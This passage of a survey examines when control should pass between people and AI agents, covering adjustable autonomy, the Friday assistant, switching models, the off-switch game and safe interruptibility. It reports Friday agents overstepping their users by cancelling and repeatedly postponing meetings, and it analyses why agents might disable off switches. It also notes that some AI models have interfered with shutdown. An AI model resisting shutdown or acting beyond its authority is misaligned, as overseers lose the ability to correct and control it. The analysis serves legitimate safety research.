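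For a second study, with 12 designers, the researchers built an agent that tracked the user's actions and decided whether to change its plan. Designers worked at the same time as the agent in about a third of 255 turns. Some completed a part that the agent hadn't reached, while others copied an unfinished piece and developed it separately. Control is still traded if a designer works on the top of a page while the agent lays out the bottom, but it becomes shared when both work on the same element.

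The reversed edits are the closest these studies come to an automation override, since the agent took control of an element, unasked, while a designer was changing it. But the agent had not recognised that the designer had done anything, whereas emergency braking responds to something the driver has failed to do. The researchers tried to remove this fault.

Other apparent cases actually involve control over the agent. *Wink* (2026) describes a monitor that detects when a coding agent departs from its instructions and redirects it. The classifier in auto mode also restrains the agent. Its strictest rules stop the agent from sending private code to an outside site, but the user can still run the command herself.

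A designer could build a deliberate automation override, such as a program that cancels a person's order to delete a live database. Such an override is less necessary on a computer than in a car about to crash, because the computer can usually hold the order and ask the person to confirm it.

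## Mathematical models of when control should pass

A program that holds an order until someone confirms it needs a rule for what to do if nobody replies. Researchers have worked out such rules mathematically by putting numbers on things like the quality of a person's decision and the harm from a delay. The numbers are usually guesses, but the models show which guesses matter most, and sometimes that a sensible-looking rule is wrong. Inagaki and Sheridan used formulas to compare a warning with an action at a single moment. Other models cover decisions that can wait, tasks in which control can pass back and forth, and agents that might resist an override.

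### How long to wait for an answer

*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) discusses software assistants that share decisions with their users. Earlier systems made a single choice, either to decide alone or to ask the user and wait. The paper proposes planning a sequence of actions instead, called a transfer-of-control strategy. For example, the system might ask the user, wait up to five minutes and then decide alone. It can also gain time, for instance by postponing the meeting that the decision is about.

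Asking is a takeover of one decision. If the user doesn't answer, the takeover fails and the system decides. To find the best time limit, T, they calculate the strategy's expected utility, which is its average value over everything that could happen:

expected utility = ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>T</sup> P(t) × [Q<sub>user</sub>(t) − W(t)] dt + P(no answer by T) × [Q<sub>system</sub>(T) − W(T)]

P(t) is the probability density of an answer at time t, Q is the expected quality of a decision by the user or the system, and W(t) is the total penalty for waiting until t. The integral adds up the cases in which the user answers in time, and the last term covers those in which she doesn't.

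Suppose people are sitting in a meeting room, and an assistant program has to decide whether they should start without its user. The user's decision would be worth 10 and the program's own 6. In any minute, she answers with probability 0.3. The first minute of waiting costs 0.4, the second 0.8, the third 1.2 and so on, as her colleagues become more impatient. On average, another minute gains

0.3 × (10 − 6) = 1.2

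so waiting pays for two minutes, breaks even in the third and loses after that.

| Program decides alone after | Expected value |
|---|---|
| 0 minutes (never asks) | 6.00 |
| 1 minute | 6.80 |
| 2 minutes | 7.08 |
| 3 minutes | 7.08 |
| 4 minutes | 6.94 |
| no limit | 5.56 |

Waiting without a limit is worse than never asking, even though the user makes much better decisions than the program.

The limit is necessary only because the harm per minute of waiting rises. If it stayed at 0.4, another minute would always be worth it. Scerri and colleagues show more generally that if the chance of an answer stays constant and the harm from waiting doesn't accelerate, a system that has asked should keep waiting indefinitely. A coding agent whose question holds up nobody else is close to this case. But for a level 3 car, waiting becomes far more harmful as the car nears a situation it can't handle,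 so it must eventually act alone by stopping.

The example also assumes that the chance of an answer stays at 0.3 however long the user has been silent. Suppose she is equally likely to be at her desk, where she answers with probability 0.6 each minute, or away, where she never answers. The chance of an answer in the first minute is still 0.3. After one silent minute, the chance that she is at her desk falls to 0.29, and the chance of an answer in the next minute is 0.17. Waiting another minute would then gain 0.7 and lose 0.8, so the program should wait one minute instead of two. The formula allows for this because P(t) can have any shape, but the designer has to know what that shape is.

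The formula has no separate term for the nuisance to the user of being asked. In the original example, asking raises the expected value from 6 to 7.08, so asking is worthwhile only if the interruption lowers that value by less than 1.08.

### An assistant that cancelled meetings

Scerri and colleagues developed these strategies after a simpler rule failed in their research group at the University of Southern California. Each member had a program called Friday, which rescheduled meetings, ordered lunch and found speakers. Friday learned from examples when to decide alone and when to ask. At first, it waited indefinitely for an answer after asking, while other people sat in the meeting room. The researchers then added a five-minute limit, after which Friday decided alone.

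In that version, a Friday wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time for a decision ran out. Another volunteered Tambe for a presentation he didn't want to give, and a third postponed the same meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

The five-minute limit was wrong for many decisions. Users took about five minutes on average to answer at their workstations, an hour on a handheld device, and two days if the question was whether they would give a presentation. If the chance of an answer is constant over time, a five-minute limit catches 63% of answers at a workstation, 8% on a handheld and about 0.2% of answers about presentations. Friday makes the remaining decisions alone, which does little harm if they are nearly as good as the user's but a lot if they are much worse.

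The 50 postponements had a different cause: Friday had learned a rule that ignored the growing annoyance of repeated postponements. Suppose that the program in the earlier example can postpone the meeting after two silent minutes, which resets the cost of waiting to 0.4 for the next minute. This returns the program to its starting position, where the expected value is 7.08 instead of 6, so postponing is worthwhile if it costs less than 1.08. If each postponement costs 0.5, the program should keep postponing for as long as the user is silent. If the first costs 0.5, the second 1.0 and the third 1.5, it should postpone at most twice.

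The researchers replaced the learned rules with a Markov decision process, a standard method for planning a sequence of actions with uncertain results. Friday could then choose a different strategy when the user left her office or the meeting was more important. Scerri and colleagues report that over several months the system made thousands of sensible decisions about when to transfer control, although they were judging their own system. Users still wanted guarantees, so the researchers let them forbid certain actions or require Friday to ask first.

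Mirsky and colleagues suggest using transfer-of-control strategies in today's AI agents. The models of when to pass control would have to account for tools that don't work as expected, whether an action can be undone, what the agent has permission to do and whether the person is available. The researchers also want users to be able to set limits without specifying every action.

Asking earlier, when waiting does little harm, would reduce the need for a time limit. Wiehr, Hirsch and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Handover in Mixed-Initiative Control for Cyber-Physical Systems*, propose that a car use planning software to search ahead for situations it can't handle, so it can warn the driver sooner or choose a route that needs no transfer. They describe a design and a planned study but no results.

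### Switching control when the person may override

In driving or flying, either the person or the automation has to be in control at every moment, and the person may try to override the automation. *Flip-Team* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) models this as a game in which both try to minimise the same total cost. Banik and Hovakimyan use nearly the same equations in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026).

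The state of the game consists of the vehicle's condition, such as its position and speed, and who is in control. At each step, the person and the automation can each do nothing or act to change who is in control. If the person is in control, the automation gets control only if both act, so it cannot override her. If the automation is in control and both act, control always passes to the person. If only the person acts, she is attempting an override, which succeeds with probability *p*.

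Each controller has a running cost. The person pays *h* for the effort of switching, and the automation pays *a* for its part. Let *D* be the extra cost of the rest of the task if the automation keeps control instead of the person taking it. Compared with leaving the automation in control, the expected savings are:

- override attempt: *pD* − *h*
- agreed transfer: *D* − *h* − *a*

An override attempt is therefore better than doing nothing if *D* is above *h*/*p*. An agreed transfer is better than an override attempt if *D* is above *a*/(1 − *p*). For an override ever to be the best choice, the first of these thresholds can't be higher than the second, which means that

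*p* ≥ *h* / (*h* + *a*)

With *h* = 0.3 and *a* = 0.2, the critical value of *p* is 0.6. The table shows the best choice for a less reliable override and a more reliable one.

| Extra cost of leaving the automation in control (*D*) | *p* = 0.4 | *p* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | do nothing | do nothing |
| 0.6 | agreed transfer | override |
| 1.0 | agreed transfer | agreed transfer |

When *p* is below the critical value, the rule should call for an agreed transfer only if *D* is above *h* + *a*, not *a*/(1 − *p*) as Banik and Hovakimyan have it. Their threshold is 0.33 when *p* is 0.4, but an agreed transfer costs 0.5, so at *D* = 0.4 their rule incurs a cost of 0.5 to avoid a cost of 0.4.

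The two papers also define *p* differently. In "Flip-Team" it is the chance that an override attempt succeeds, which depends on factors such as interface delays. In "Principled Authority Switching" it is the person's tendency to override when she has the opportunity. The second meaning fits the equations less well, because the switching cost then applies even when she does nothing. If the cost applied only when she acted, an override would save *p*(*D* − *h*) on average. That is positive whenever *D* is above *h*, however rarely she acts, so the critical value would disappear.

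They suggest estimating her tendency to override by dividing the number of overrides by the number of occasions when she could have overridden. This ratio is a poor guide to what she would do in an emergency if most of those occasions gave her no reason to act. The rate at which people interrupted Claude Code, 5% to 9% of turns, has the same limitation.

Banik and Hovakimyan tested the model on a simulated car that had to stay in its lane and a simulated drone that had to descend to a set height. They calculated a worst-case cost for the car and averaged 1,000 simulated runs for the drone.

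| Who was in control | Car | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| automation throughout | 270.2 | 45.6 |
| person throughout | 222.5 | 43.2 |
| switching by a simple rule | 230.2 | 55.3 |
| switching by the model | 219.8 | 40.5 |

Switching control according to the model reduced the cost by 19% compared with leaving the car to the automation, but by only about 1% compared with leaving it to the person. For the drone, the reductions were 11% and 6%. The figures in the paper's conclusion, 47% and 35%, don't match its results.

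The most useful result is probably that the drone's simple rule, which gave control to the person whenever the drone was too far from its target state, performed worse than never switching at all. The software in Chiou and colleagues' robot used a similar rule and often came into conflict with the operator.

In both tests, the "person" was a second control program that corrected errors faster at a higher cost. Each test lasted only three seconds, about as long as drivers in experiments take to respond to one takeover request. In that time, the model's rule switched control of the drone an average of 1.8 times. The model might suit slower tasks better, but someone would first have to measure *h*, *a* and *p* for real operators.

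### The off-switch game

Banik and Hovakimyan assume that the person and the automation have the same goal and know what it is. In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), an agent is supposed to serve a person but is unsure what she wants. The paper examines when such an agent would leave its off switch working.

An agent with a fixed goal has a reason to disable its off switch even if nobody has programmed it to protect itself. A robot sent to fetch coffee can't do so while it is off. In the game, the robot can act before the person can stop it, announce the action and wait for her decision, or switch itself off.

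Suppose the robot estimates that an action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Switching the robot off is worth 0.

| Robot's choice | If the action is good | If the action is harmful | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| act at once | 10 | −10 | 2 |
| switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| defer to a perfect judge | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| wait, with a 40% chance of a random power cut | 6 | −6 | 1.2 |

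The perfect judge and the power cut both stop the robot 40% of the time. The judge is useful because she stops only the harmful actions, so the robot can learn about what she wants from her decision. It can't learn this from a power cut, so a robot that treated her as another source of power cuts would do better to disable the switch.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write the incentive to defer as

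Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

where U is the value of the action to the person, E is the average over the robot's beliefs, and π(U) is the probability that she lets an action of that value go ahead. In the example, Δ is 6 − 2 = 4. They prove that it is never negative if the person always judges correctly, and that it is positive if the robot thinks the action could be either good or harmful.

If she makes the wrong decision at rate *e*, she lets through a good action with probability 1 − *e* and a harmful one with probability *e*. Deferring is then worth

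0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 10 × *e* = 6 − 10*e*

and loses its advantage over acting at *e* = 0.4. That is also the probability that the action is harmful. When the possible gain and loss are equal, a robot that would otherwise act should defer only if the person is less likely to be wrong than it is.

Real people probably make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues represent this with

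π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

where a larger β means a less reliable judge. At β = 5, a person makes the wrong decision 12% of the time when the action is worth +10 or −10, but 45% of the time when it is worth +1 or −1. A robot that is 60% confident should defer to her on the important decision and make the trivial one itself.

The same reasoning can justify ignoring a person altogether. For example, a car driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer him an off switch, because the car has little uncertainty about what it is supposed to do and the toddler is a very poor judge of its driving.

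### Mistaken beliefs and private information

The argument for deferring depends on the robot's beliefs, which may be wrong. An overconfident robot can bypass a person when her help would be most valuable. Suppose the robot is 99% confident that the action is good, although the true probability is still 60%. By its own calculation, it should defer only to someone who is wrong less than 1% of the time. If the person is wrong 5% of the time, the robot acts at once. The true value of acting is 2, while deferring would have been worth 5.5.

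Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should give machines an appropriate level of uncertainty about their goals. That would help, but a robot that learns what people want will normally become less uncertain over time, and its incentive to defer to a fallible person will shrink. This may be harmless if the robot's confidence is justified, but a person watching it may not be able to tell whether it is.

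*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the mathematics to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. This removes some unrealistic assumptions about how people make mistakes. False beliefs remain a problem because the robot still calculates the statistics from its own beliefs.

A more uncertain system also asks more questions, which can make the person a worse judge. If she stops only 13.6% of harmful actions, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did, and never stops a good one, deferring is worth 2.54 in the original example. That is still better than acting at once, because she blocks no good actions, but most of the benefit of deferring is lost. If asking reduced the payoff by more than 0.54, acting at once would be better.

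The person may also lack information that the agent has. Suppose an agent that looks after a company's computers detects an intruder and starts disconnecting machines. The person in charge sees only that customers are losing service, so she stops the agent. Her decision is reasonable given what she knows, but wrong, and an agent that expected her to make it would do better by not waiting for her. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) studies such situations.

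The agent could give its evidence when it announces the action, which works if she can check the evidence in time. If she can't, she has to take the agent's word for it, and an agent with a faulty sensor would give her the same explanation. Her own private information can also be a reason to keep the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that even an agent that knows exactly what a person wants may lack a fact that she has, and choose something she knows to be disastrous.

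### Keeping interruptions out of what an agent learns

In the off-switch game, the agent calculates whether to accept an override. Another approach keeps overrides out of the calculation. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) applies this approach to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward.

Their example is a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or go outside to fetch more. Sorting earns a reward of 0.6 and bringing in a box earns 1, because fetching is more important. It rains on half of the robot's trips, and a person has to shut it down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing for those trips. If we ignore the time each job takes, going outside earns 0.5 on average, less than the 0.6 for sorting. The robot learns to stay indoors, though nobody wanted to discourage it from going out. By the same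 process, a robot could learn to disable the button that stops it.

Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if it eventually learns to behave as though nobody will interrupt it again. They treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour. While a person holds down a button, the agent follows fixed instructions, such as standing still. Whether it then learns to avoid interruptions depends on how it updates its estimate of each action's value, and they compare two standard methods for doing this.

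Q-learning: new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × [reward + γ × value of the *best* next action]

Sarsa: new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × [reward + γ × value of the next action *actually taken*]

Here α sets how fast the agent learns, and γ makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones. Take a simplified version of the warehouse in which the robot makes one choice a day. Sorting earns 0.6 and ends the day. Going outside earns nothing at first, but the robot can then carry a box, for a reward of 1, or stop, for a reward of 0. In rain, the person forces it to stop. With γ = 0.9, the two methods eventually give these values to going outside:

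- Q-learning: 0.9 × 1 = 0.9
- Sarsa: 0.9 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0) = 0.45

The value of sorting, 0.6, lies between them. The Q-learning robot keeps going outside because the best action there is still to carry a box, however often someone prevents it. The Sarsa robot includes the forced stops in its estimate and learns to stay in. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa is not. A small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too, if it updates with the action the robot would have chosen without the interruption.

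The proof requires the button to be designed to fail sometimes, because if people always interrupted the robot in some situation, it might never explore enough to find out what works there. The failures must become rarer over time, but on one schedule that satisfies the proof, the button could still fail 1% of the time after the robot had been in the same situation 10,000 times. That may be acceptable in a simulator, but not when a robot is near a cliff. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether the failures could disappear faster.

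Safe interruptibility and the off-switch game differ on what a robot should learn when a person stops it. In the off-switch game, the robot treats being stopped as evidence about what the person wants. A safely interruptible robot learns nothing from being stopped, which makes sense only if its rewards are already correct. That assumption is reasonable if the person is keeping the robot out of the rain. But if she stops it because the designers forgot to penalise running over people's feet, the robot will try to do the same thing again.

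Orseau and Armstrong also prove a weaker version of their result for an idealised agent that can learn to act well in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. No one could build this agent, but it shows that a learner need not resist interruption, even if it is highly intelligent. They don't know whether the result extends to policy-search methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly instead of estimating the value of each action. Developers commonly use these methods to train language models. In tests since 2025, AI models have often accepted shutdown, but some have interfered with it, sometimes despite explicit instructions to allow it.

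Scheduled interruptions are also a problem. If someone switches the warehouse robot off at two o'clock every morning, it should put down whatever it is carrying a few minutes before. A robot that behaves as though nobody will ever interrupt it has no reason to put its load down early. Orseau and Armstrong think this may need a completely different solution, because the robot would have to plan for the interruption without trying to avoid it.
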